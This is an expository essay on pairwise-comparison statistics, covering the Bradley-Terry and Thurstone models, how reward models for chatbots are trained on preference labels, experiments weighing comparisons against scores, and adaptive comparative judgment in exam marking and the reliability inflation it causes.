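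Bradley also works through a taste test of four versions of a product. People made 372 comparisons, but none between the third version and the fourth. The model still predicts that the third would beat the fourth 62% of the time, because both had been compared with the other two versions. The model also passes the test of fit. In Bradley's experience, it usually fitted data on food and consumer products. When it didn't, one item often had a characteristic the others lacked, which swayed people's choices whenever that item appeared.

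### What the scores cannot show

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. If each group were compared only within itself, ten dreadful essays could get the same scores as ten superb ones. Thurstone's zero for vagrancy was arbitrary and didn't mean that the students thought vagrancy harmless. To relate the scores to an outside standard, researchers need a reference point. Jones and Davies describe studies that mixed in scripts whose grades were already known.

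The unit is relative too, because it depends on how well judges can tell the items apart. If more careful judges picked A over B 9 times in 10 instead of 7, the gap would rise from 0.85 to 2.20, even though the essays hadn't changed. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his law's unit of measurement "frankly subjective".

The comparisons must also link all the items. If judges compare A with B and C with D but never compare across the two pairs, the distance between the pairs could be anything. Links aren't enough if the results are too one-sided. If A wins all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising with A's score, so A has no finite best score. Hamilton and colleagues give the exact condition, from a 1957 paper by Ford: for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.

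Butler and Whelan (2004), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give algorithms for finding the results that cause this trouble. Another remedy is to assume a limit on how far apart the scores can be. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that without such a limit the worst-case error is infinite. Bradley thought the problem unusual in practice, but it can arise when items differ a lot, because a unanimous vote that one item ranks above another doesn't show by how much. Trynes (1993) asked 78 New Zealanders to compare 10 crimes, from murder to the possession and use of cannabis. So many percentages were at the extremes that Trynes had to use a version of Case V designed for incomplete data.

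A single line of scores also can't represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some circles happen by chance. In the worked example with 84%, the probability of this circle is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%, and the opposite circle is equally likely. About 15% of sets of three choices would therefore be circular even if the model were true. Circles are evidence against the model only if they repeatedly run in the same direction.

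Such circles could arise if judges weigh several qualities and ignore small differences. Suppose a teacher picks the better-argued essay, or the better-written one if the arguments are nearly equal. Essay C is argued slightly better than B, and B slightly better than A, but A is the best written and C the worst. She picks A over B and B over C for their writing, then C over A because the difference in argument is large enough to notice.

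Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people made consistent and predictable circular choices under some experimental conditions. One of his tasks used simple lotteries. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, write that early replications supported his results but later work cast doubt on the evidence. *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences in individuals was lacking. It would therefore be rash to reject the model because of circular preferences.

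A group can produce circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three judges rank the essays A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each essay wins as often as it loses, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

Pooling can also hide simpler disagreements. In an experiment in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. Each judge compared every pair five times, so each diet appeared in ten comparisons per judge.

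| Diet | Wins with judge 1 | Wins with judge 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The judges differed significantly from each other, and judge 1 almost always rejected the diet that judge 2 liked best. The pooled scores describe neither judge's preferences. The totals look like the choices of people who could hardly taste a difference, and a test on the pooled data shows no significant preference.

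Thurstone foresaw this problem and thought it safe to treat a group like a single judge only if it was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimen. Researchers can use statistics to look for judges whose choices depart from the fitted scores, but Jones and Davies rarely find these statistics informative.

### The same likelihood in a reward model

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and calculates a score, r. For each pairwise label, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the network has predicted badly:

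loss = −log[1 / (1 + e^−[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])]

The expression inside the brackets is the Bradley-Terry probability that the preferred answer wins, so minimising the total loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the labellers' choices. If the network scores two answers at 1.85 and 1.00, it predicts that the first will win 70% of the time. The loss is 0.36 if the labeller prefers the first answer and 1.20 if she prefers the second. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training a network to reduce this loss as the canonical way to build a reward model.

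Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this loss for pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards that the network gave to each moment in it. If a person called two clips equally good, the researchers counted half a win for each, and they dropped pairs that the person couldn't compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. This assumption caps the predicted chance of a win at 95%, whereas in the plain model it approaches 100% as the gap in scores grows.

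Reward models usually have far fewer comparisons per item than older uses of the model did. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public "arena" in which people compare chatbots. There, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In typical reward-model training data, each answer appears in only one comparison. If each answer had a separate score, every result would be unanimous and no pair would be linked to any other. The network avoids this problem by scoring answers from their features, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar answers. Thurstone's check on individual items relied on comparing each offence with many others, so it can't be repeated with these data. Developers have to test the network's predictions on pairs that they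 kept out of training instead.

Disagreement between labellers also remains hidden. Sun and colleagues show that the usual formula follows if each labeller has a fixed preference and the only randomness is in which labeller gets the pair. The loss is the same whether 70% of labellers firmly prefer the first answer or every labeller is unsure and would pick it 70% of the time, so a predicted probability of 70% could mean either.

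In reward models, the zero point is missing separately for each prompt, because labellers usually compare answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to each prompt's scores doesn't change any predicted preference. The labels therefore can't determine whether a good answer to a hard question should score above a mediocre answer to an easy one. This matters if a developer wants to set a minimum score for every answer, but not if she only wants to pick the best of several answers to one prompt. Sun and colleagues propose asking labellers to compare answers to different prompts, which would help put the scores on a common scale. The scores would still only be relative, so someone would have to decide which ones are good enough.

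## What one comparison tells and what one score tells

We can turn Price's marks of 64 and 58 into a comparison, but we can't recover the marks from it. Scores therefore seem to contain more information than comparisons, so it is puzzling that asking for comparisons could give better results.

According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, no calculation on a set of data can increase the information the data carry about something else. Finding the higher of two marks is such a calculation, so comparisons derived from marks can't carry more information about the essays than the marks do. But the theorem doesn't cover comparisons that Price makes directly, because they aren't calculated from marks. Those can be better if comparing produces smaller errors than scoring.

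### The error that scoring adds

Suppose A is 1 unit better than B, and Price's impression of each essay is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. When she compares the essays, the two errors combine into one with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41, so the probability that she picks A is

Φ(1/1.41) = 76%

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations.

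Now suppose Price scores each essay on a very fine scale and a clerk checks which score is higher. If her scores record her impressions exactly, the clerk also gets the order right 76% of the time. Scoring does worse only if it adds error, which can happen because Price may give the same impression different scores on different occasions. If this adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 unit to each score, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and the clerk is right only Φ(1/2) = 69% of the time.

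More generally, write τ for the standard deviation of the error in an impression and ρ for that of the error in turning an impression into a score. The chances of ordering the pair correctly are

comparing: Φ(gap / √(2τ²))

scoring: Φ(gap / √(2τ² + 2ρ²))

The formulas differ only in ρ, so the advantage of comparing comes entirely from the error that scoring adds, unless seeing both essays together also makes Price's impressions more accurate. In that case, τ would be smaller for comparing.

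Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose Price adds no other error but uses a scale with steps 2 units wide, so that A and B often get the same score. If a tie counts as half right, her scores order the pair correctly about 70% of the time, averaged over where the steps fall. With steps 1 unit wide, they do so 74% of the time. A coarse scale can therefore make scoring look worse than comparison even if Price judges equally well in both formats.

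These figures assume that one person scores both essays. If Price scores A and Quinn scores B, a 1-unit spread in severity among raters also lowers the figure from 76% to 69%, unless a statistical model corrects for it.

Experiments disagree about whether ρ is large. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) reviews attempts to distinguish it from the error in the impression. In 1983 Nosofsky presented the same stimulus several times before moving on to the next. He assumed that people average out the errors in their impressions but that the error in placing the average on a scale stays the same. He found appreciable errors of both kinds. In 2009 Benjamin and colleagues applied the idea to memory, with groups of one, two or four words to recognise, and estimated that the scale error was large. But in 2012 Kellen and colleagues compared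 ratings with choices among four options in their own memory experiments and found almost no scale error.

The size of ρ evidently depends on the task or the method, and these experiments didn't measure it for anything like an essay. Cabrera and colleagues also mention that Wickelgren speculated in 1968 that the scale error grows with the number of categories. If he was right, a finer scale would reduce ties but increase ρ.

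### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran experiments on the puzzle using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They devised seven tasks and recruited 100 workers for each, paying each person 20 cents. Each worker got one of two versions of a task at random. In the circle task, for example, some workers estimated what percentage of a box a circle filled, while others saw two circles and picked the bigger one.

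The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive scores from the same worker was higher. This cancelled out any consistent harshness in that worker's scoring. If the scores still had a higher error rate, the cause would have to be something else, such as error in using the scale.

Shah and colleagues' later *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports the same seven tasks with several different figures. The table gives the error rate for direct comparisons first, then the rate for comparisons derived from scores.

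| Task | 2014 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% against 18% | 6% against 17% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% against 31% | 20% against 29% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% against 17% | 13% against 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% against 46% | 17% against 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% against 46% | 40% against 42% |
| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% against 27% | 31% against 35% |
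| Quality of an advertising tagline | 29% against 31% | 44% against 42% |

The largest gap in the 2014 version, for distances, shrank from 29 percentage points to 3 in the later version. Direct comparison still had the lower error rate in six of the seven tasks, but most of the differences are small. With about 50 workers per version and at most a couple of dozen items each, chance could easily produce the gaps for ages, distances and spelling. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps for circles and piano notes, the other two tasks with right answers.

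Those two tasks are also the closest to the laboratory experiments on tones and lines. They require people to express a sensation in units that few ever use, such as the frequency of a note, so it isn't surprising that scoring added a lot of error. People have much more practice guessing ages.

The last two tasks in the table have no right answer, so Shah and colleagues counted how often workers disagreed. Differences of taste raise that figure in either format, so it doesn't measure error in the same sense. If it is the chance that two workers disagree, it can hardly exceed 50%, the rate that coin tosses would produce. The figures for judging taglines were 44% and 42%, so on that reading workers agreed only a little more often than coin tosses would, and comparing didn't help. This matters for reward models because rating a tagline for originality, clarity and relevance is the task most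 like judging a chatbot's answer.

The treatment of ties also affects the measured gap between the two formats. In the tasks with right answers, a tie between two scores counted as half an error, which is the average error for a worker who has to choose between two equal impressions. But workers who give two photographs the same round number, such as 40, may still have a slight sense of who is older. They have to use that sense when they compare the photographs directly, but it is lost when they round their scores. Some of the gap may therefore come from rounding.

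The experiment also changed both the form of the answer and what workers saw. In the circle task, workers who compared saw two circles side by side, while workers who scored saw one circle per question. Either difference could explain the gap. A third version, in which workers saw two circles and estimated the size of each, would have distinguished these explanations. That test would be more useful to a developer deciding what labellers should record about two answers on one screen.

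Comparing was quicker in every task. In the later figures, the median worker finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time the scoring version took. But the comparison version presented the same items in pairs, so workers may have had only half as many answers to give. In the age task, for example, the median time was 31 seconds for comparing and 70 seconds for scoring. If the ten photographs made five pairs, that is about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 seconds per score. Comparing would then save time mainly because workers give fewer answers. The times could be quite different for exam scripts, which take far longer to read than photographs take to view.

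### How many scores a comparison is worth

A comparison can be right more often than a pair of scores and still be less useful, because it doesn't measure how far apart the two items are. Developers need to know which format produces better fitted scores for the same effort.

The noise calculation gives a rough answer when all the items are close in quality. Suppose judges give n answers about d items, with the scores spread evenly over the items or the comparisons spread evenly over all possible pairs. For large numbers of items and answers, the variance of the error in each fitted score is approximately

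comparing: (π/2) × τ² × d/n

scoring: (τ² + ρ²) × d/n

The factor π/2, about 1.57, comes from recording only the winner of each comparison. If scoring adds no error, reaching the same precision takes 57% more comparisons than scores. If ρ equals τ, as in the example with 69%, it takes 21% fewer. The two formats need equal numbers of judgments when ρ is about three quarters of τ.

This calculation counts the number of answers collected. If the main cost is reading, as it is with long essays, each comparison costs as much as two scores, and ρ must be nearly one and a half times τ before comparisons are the better choice. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same error rates, depending on whether she pays by the answer or by the amount read.

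The error rates in the later version of the Mechanical Turk experiments give a rough idea of ρ. If every pair in a task had the same gap, ρ would be about 1.3 times τ for circles, 1.1 for piano notes, 0.6 for ages and 0.5 for distances. At these values, comparisons would do better per answer for circles and notes, and scores would do better for ages and distances. None of the four values is high enough for comparisons to do better per reading. These values are only indicative, because the gaps actually varied between pairs, and rounding and chance also affect the error rates.

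Shah and colleagues took a more general approach. Their Theorem 1 concerns the worst case, meaning the error that the best possible method would make on the hardest set of true scores. They assume that the true scores lie between −B and B and that n is large. They write σ_c for the standard deviation of the noise in one score and σ_o for that of the noise in one comparison. In the notation used above, σ_c² is τ² + ρ² and σ_o² is 2τ². The average squared error per item is then

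scoring: σ_c² × d/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)]

Here κ is the probability that an item at the top of the range beats one at the bottom, multiplied by the probability that it loses. κ gets smaller as the range widens and the top item wins nearly every time.

In the theorem, the error scales with d/n for both formats, so doubling the number of answers halves the error and doubling the number of items doubles it. If comparisons are better than ratings for 100 items, having 1,000 items doesn't by itself make them worse, provided the noise and the range stay the same and there are enough answers. This wasn't obvious in advance, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items.

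The constants are less useful. Since κ is at most 1/4, the theorem can prove comparisons better only if the noise in a score is at least nine times the noise in a comparison, and can prove scores better only if it is less than a seventieth. The example with Price, where B is 1, has stricter requirements: σ_c must be above about 44 to prove comparisons better and below about 0.01 to prove scores better. Price's σ_c is 1 if scoring adds no error and 1.41 if it adds an error of 1 unit. Both values fall between these limits, as most practical cases probably do, so the theorem doesn't show which method is better.

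Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would require tighter constants. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later raised the lower bound on the error of comparisons. That widens the range of cases in which scores are provably more accurate, but it can't prove that comparisons are more accurate, because that depends on the upper bound on their error.

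The later paper also makes a small mistake in connecting the theorem to the experiments. The researchers treat the lower error rates of direct comparisons as grounds for assuming that σ_o is smaller than σ_c. But a comparison derived from two scores contains the noise of both, and that noise has a standard deviation of 1.41σ_c. A lower error rate for direct comparisons therefore shows only that σ_o is below 1.41σ_c. By the rough estimates above, σ_o was smaller than σ_c for circles and piano notes but larger for ages and distances.

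The theorem also assumes that all pairs are compared equally often. If judges compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, errors accumulate along the chain, and in the worst case the total error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, rather than the square. In another experiment, with 140 workers per task, estimates were generally best when any pair could be compared and worst when the pairs formed a chain. Scoring doesn't require choosing which items to pair, because each score refers to a single item.

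For three of the seven tasks, Shah and colleagues also tested the final estimates. They drew five workers at random from each format, fitted scores to their answers, and repeated this 100 times. For the scoring format, the fitted score was the average of the five workers' numbers. They rescaled all the results to the same range, then measured the squared error and the rank correlation with the truth, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The figures for the comparison format come first.

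| Task | Squared error (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 against 0.350 | 0.28 against 0.13 |
| Distance between cities | 0.168 against 0.330 | 0.55 against 0.09 |
| Pitch of a piano note | 0.444 against 0.508 | 0.51 against 0.30 |

Comparisons gave a better order in all three tasks, but their squared error was clearly lower only for distances. The other two differences are within the margins of error in the later version.

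The result for distances is hard to accept. A worker who puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order has a rank correlation of about 0.6 on those pairs, and one who gets 46% wrong has a correlation of 0.08. The averaged scores reached only 0.09, which fits the 46% error rate first reported and not the 20% reported later. This test's results are the same in both versions of the paper, so they may rest on the data behind the old figure. A few wild guesses in miles may also have distorted the averages. That would be a weakness of scores, because a careless comparison can do only limited damage, but a researcher could deal with it by using medians instead of averages.

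The practical advice in the 2014 paper is sounder than the test. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few answers in each format on items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. Nobody knows the true values for quality judgments, so a developer would need a substitute, such as the consensus of many careful judges.

### Spending one budget on both formats

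A developer can collect both ratings and comparisons. Two papers from 2026 simulate splitting a fixed budget between them.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and a fixed threshold. This puts ratings and comparisons on one latent scale, so a single model can learn from both. The paper's first simulation used 100 items and assumed that a rating took as much effort as a comparison. The items to rate and the pairs to compare were chosen at random, and judges could report how much better one item was, not just which was better. Using only ratings, only comparisons or an even split recovered the true scores almost equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons.

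Mixing ratings and comparisons helped once the researchers changed the setting. They weighted the best items much more heavily when measuring accuracy and drew the true scores from a distribution with a few extreme values. They also collected the ratings first and used them to choose pairs of promising items to compare. In the version with the largest gain, a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, both kinds of answer were binary, and items belonged to known groups. With the largest budget, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 for either format alone to over 0.9 for a mixture. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget.

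With yes-or-no ratings, an excellent item and a very good one both pass the threshold nearly every time, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart. Comparisons can, but when pairs are chosen at random, many comparisons are wasted on items that nobody would choose. Part of the gain from mixing ratings and comparisons may therefore come from choosing pairs well rather than from mixing as such, because there were no ratings to guide the choice when the whole budget went to comparisons.

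The largest budget was also enough for 1,000 ratings of every item. Fageot and colleagues concede that a single user is unlikely to give several independent ratings of the same item. Typical reward-model data offers even less opportunity for early judgments to guide later ones, because each answer appears in only one comparison.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, consider much smaller budgets. The task is to pick the best few items from a pool of 10 to 160, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. A rating uses 1 unit of the budget, a comparison uses 2 or 3, and the budget is 4 units per item. With 40 items, that allows 160 ratings, 80 comparisons at 2 units each, or 53 comparisons at 3 units each. After each answer, an algorithm chooses what to ask next. They measured how far the total quality of the chosen items fell short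 of the best possible choice, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs for each setting.

Ratings alone produced shortfalls 1.34 to 15.9 times those of the mixed method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when each comparison used 2 units of the budget, so ratings added little. When each comparison used 3 units, the shortfall rose by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% for the mixture, which could collect more ratings instead. In the setting where the researchers describe spending in detail, the algorithm mostly collected ratings in the first half of the budget, then gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cutoff. Spending the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons did worse than the algorithm in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

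These results depend heavily on the accuracy assumed for each format. The researchers assumed that a rating of a random item is correct 75% of the time and a comparison of a random pair 85% of the time. In the noise calculation, these figures make ρ about 1.7 times τ, a larger ratio than the rough estimate for any of the four Mechanical Turk tasks above. Ratings therefore did poorly partly because of the simulation's assumptions. If ratings added less error, they would presumably remain useful for longer.

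Goldberger and Rudi also tested the algorithm with wrong assumptions about judges' accuracy. When judges were more accurate than assumed, at 85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons, the algorithm gave too much weight to early thumbs-up ratings and switched to comparisons too soon. Its shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than it would have been with the true accuracies. A developer who wants to mix the formats would therefore need to measure how accurate her own labellers are at each.

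## Comparative judgment in exam marking

Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at the Cambridge exam board, brought Thurstone's method into British exam research. He and a colleague tried it on language exams in 1993, and over the next decade researchers used it mainly to check whether different boards' exams were of the same standard. In *Let's stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) proposed using comparisons to grade the candidates themselves.

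Pollitt's main argument was about validity. A marker usually makes many small decisions about a script, each worth a mark or two, and adds up the marks. Markers agree better on small decisions, so exam boards favour questions that can be marked this way, and exam writers may have to give up the questions they wanted to ask. Pollitt also doubted that the total would match the quality of the whole script. When senior examiners met to set grade boundaries, they would find some scripts with the boundary mark unworthy of an A and some lower-scoring scripts good enough for one. This shows that marks and overall judgments differ, but not which is right.

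Comparative judgment was hard to use on a large scale because several judges needed the same script. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, recalls a trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which six judges sat around a table with 20 design portfolios and kept having to wait for one another. Online, any number of judges could look at the same portfolio at once. Goldsmiths worked with Pollitt and a software company on a system that also chose the pairs, and 28 judges used it to assess 357 portfolios in 2009. Pollitt published a full account of this method, adaptive comparative judgment, in 2012.

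### From pairs of scripts to grades

Whitehouse and Pollitt's 2012 study followed most of the procedure with 564 essays from a geography exam for 17-year-olds. The essays discussed whether "soft" engineering manages river floods better than "hard" engineering. Sixteen of the 23 judges had recently been examiners for the exam board, and the others were teachers without relevant examining experience.

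Each judge saw two essays on a screen and picked the one that showed more of what is important in geography. The judges had two short statements of the subject's aims but no mark scheme. Half the judgments took less than 133 seconds.

In the first round the system paired essays at random. In the next two it paired essays with equal numbers of wins, as chess organisers do in "Swiss" tournaments. From the fourth round on, it fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the results so far and paired essays with similar provisional scores. It also kept one essay from each pair on the screen for the judge's next comparison, so the judge had less to read. The model treats these judgments as independent even though they share an essay. Pollitt reports that designs of this kind have shown no statistical sign of a problem.

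Adaptive pairing is meant to avoid comparisons with an obvious winner. If p is the probability that the first script wins, a comparison contributes information p(1 − p), which is largest when the scripts are equal. Scores are in logits, the unit of log-odds, so a gap of 1 logit means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring script wins.

| Gap in logits | Chance that the better script wins | Information, as a share of the maximum |
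|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 96% |
| 1.00 | 73% | 79% |
| 1.39 | 80% | 64% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 36% |

How much matching scripts of similar quality saves depends on how widely the scripts differ. If the true scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, random pairs carry about 50% of the maximum information on average, so even perfect matching could only halve the number of comparisons. With a standard deviation of 5 logits, random pairs average about 22%, so perfect matching could save more than three quarters of the comparisons.

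The geography judges made 3,519 comparisons, 2.2% of all possible pairs, and each essay appeared in about 12 of them. The final scores ran from −12.7 to 10.5 logits. The software flagged four judges whose choices often contradicted the fitted scores, and three of them had no relevant examining experience. Judges who took longer tended to agree less with the others.

Whitehouse and Pollitt produced scores but didn't set grades. In Pollitt's 2004 design, judges would also compare some new scripts with scripts from earlier years, which would put both on one scale so that the old grade boundaries could be applied to the new scripts. The system would then look for scripts whose score lay within one standard error of a boundary. If the boundary were at 1.0 and the standard error 0.5, a script at 1.3 would need more comparisons, while a script at 2.4 would get its grade without them. Pollitt hoped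 this would replace the examiners' meetings. The exam board OCR has since piloted comparative judgment for setting boundaries, according to the Cambridge journal Research Matters (2022).

The cost of examiners' time was a serious obstacle. Pollitt estimated that examiners could make about 10 comparisons in the time they were paid to mark an A-level script, whereas about 25 would always be enough for a safe result. He thought that well-chosen pairs could reduce the number needed to below 20, and suggested using teachers' rankings of their own pupils for more data. Whitehouse and Pollitt calculated that 60 judges would need nearly 15 hours each to compare one essay from each of the exam's 23,000 candidates. That figure seems to allow only about one judgment per essay. With as many judgments per essay as in their own study, each judge would need almost 90 hours.

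### Scale separation reliability

Researchers usually report the reliability of such scores as scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that reflects true differences:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the geography study, SD was 4.96 and the typical standard error was 0.81, so

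SSR = (24.60 − 0.66) / 24.60 = 0.97

Anything that spreads out the scores without raising their standard errors will raise SSR. With a standard error of 1, for example, SSR is 0.75 if the SD of the scores is 2 and 0.94 if it is 4.

Other early studies with adaptive pairing reported very high reliabilities, including 0.95 for the 357 design portfolios and 0.96 for 1,000 pieces of children's writing. Pollitt (2012) wrote in *Comparative judgement for assessment* that the method could produce "extremely reliable results". Whitehouse and Pollitt compared their 0.97 with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar geography question. But the 0.97 is for scores that each combine about 12 comparisons, while the 0.59 measures agreement between single marks.

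Larger collections of studies give more modest results. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 assessments. It took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work to reach an SSR of 0.70, and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They accept SSR as a proxy for agreement between different groups of judges, but recommend that researchers aim for 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7.

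Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, recommend at least 41 comparisons per item. The gap between 10 and 41 is smaller than it looks, because they were asking how many comparisons are needed before SSR itself can be trusted. They simulated judgments so that they knew the true scores, used no adaptive pairing, and chose a number that would be safe even for a small set of very similar items. They point out that scores based on fewer comparisons may well be reliable, but SSR can't establish this in any one study.

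All these figures describe scores that combine many comparisons. The standard formula for the reliability of a shortened test converts an SSR of 0.70 from 10 to 14 comparisons per script to between 0.14 and 0.19 for a single comparison. The high reliabilities from exams therefore don't apply to typical reward-model data, which has one comparison per answer.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

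In 2015 Bramley tested adaptive pairing on simulated random data. The scripts had no real differences between them, so the true reliability was zero. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) report in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that scale separation reliability (SSR) could still exceed 0.8.

As an extreme example, suppose that 100 scripts are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. In the first round, 50 scripts win and 50 lose. If the system then compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the only evidence about the gap between the two groups is the first round, which the winners won 50–0. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, unless the software applies some correction.

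If the system had kept pairing scripts at random, about half of the later pairs would have matched a first-round winner with a first-round loser, and the losers would have won about half of those. After nine more rounds, the first-round winners would have won roughly 164 of 277 comparisons against the losers, or 59%. The estimated gap between the groups would have shrunk to about 0.4 logits.

Real systems don't separate scripts so strictly, but they do make early luck affect scores for longer. A script that has been lucky is compared with other high-scoring scripts, many of which have been lucky too. It can keep its high score by winning half of these comparisons, whereas winning half against average scripts would bring its score back to average. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes how, when two strong scripts are compared, one has to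 win, and its score then rises further because it has beaten a strong opponent. Many repeat comparisons would correct this, but most studies have too few.

Hamilton and Tawn also show that the rule for choosing pairs drops out of the likelihood. A given set of results produces the same scores whether the pairs were chosen randomly or adaptively, so fitting the model in the usual way can't remove the bias. The bias arises because adaptive pairing makes results that lead to extreme scores more likely.

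The standard errors don't reveal the problem either. The usual formula for a script's standard error is

SE = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over its comparisons)

This formula ignores how the system chose the pairs, and closely matched pairs make the sum as large as possible. With 12 evenly matched comparisons, the standard error is 1/√(12 × 0.25), or 0.58. If luck has spread the scores of identical scripts to a standard deviation of 1.5, then

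SSR = (2.25 − 0.33) / 2.25 = 0.85

although there is nothing to measure.

Adaptive pairing is based on computerised tests that give harder questions to pupils who are doing well. Verhavert and colleagues explain that those tests avoid this kind of inflation because their designers have already measured each question's difficulty on several hundred students. Adaptive comparative judgment, by contrast, estimates the scores of both scripts in a pair from the same few results.

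### The experiment with 150 essays

Pollitt objected in 2015 that Bramley's simulations didn't resemble real data. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) tested whether real judgments would show the same inflation. Examiners compared English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. One group judged 150 essays with adaptive pairing, and another judged the same essays in random pairs. The table gives the figures from the final version of the study, which differ slightly from those in the conference paper.

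| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores, in logits | 4.65 | 1.77 |
| SSR | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The first group also compared 20 of the essays in nearly every possible pair. The researchers used the resulting scores, which didn't depend on the adaptive choice of pairs, to estimate how much that choice had stretched the scale. Correcting for the stretch lowered the adaptive SSR from 0.97 to 0.84.

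Hamilton and Tawn's reanalysis supports this. Combining all the comparisons gives a standard deviation of only 1.52 logits, about a third of the adaptive figure. If the true standard deviation is about 1.5, then 14.4 comparisons per essay could give an SSR of at most 0.89, below the reported 0.97, even if every pair were perfectly matched.

The corrected figure of 0.84 is well above 0.72, which suggests that adaptive pairing helped somewhat. Random pairing would have needed about twice as many comparisons to reach 0.84. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays. If the adaptive scores were more reliable, one would expect them to correlate better. The two sets of judges were different people, so we can't tell from this comparison how much adaptive pairing helps. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is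 comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, later used the same essays to compare the method with marking.

Pollitt's objection relied on simulations, and he had taken a realistic spread of scores for them from earlier adaptive studies. Bramley and Vitello answered that this was circular, because adaptive pairing might have inflated the spread in those studies too.

### Repairing the method

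Kimbell describes how the company that ran the software did its own check, in which two separate groups of judges assessed the same International Baccalaureate essays. SSR was 0.95, but the two groups' results correlated at only 0.64. Comparing separate groups tests reliability more directly than SSR does, because luck in one group's early rounds can't carry over to the other's. In two mathematics studies with the same software, though, separate groups correlated at 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of around 0.9, so the inflation isn't always large.

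Two of the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated many assessments and found that inflation was greatest in the first ten rounds and when judges could barely tell the items apart. The original system was designed to pair items about 0.67 logits apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a gap of at least 1.5 logits with at least 15 rounds of judging, or 2.5 logits with at least 12. Kimbell reports that Bramley thought a gap of 1.5 logits sensible and agreed that 15 rounds should remove the inflation. RM Compare, the product that now uses the system, has adopted the changes.

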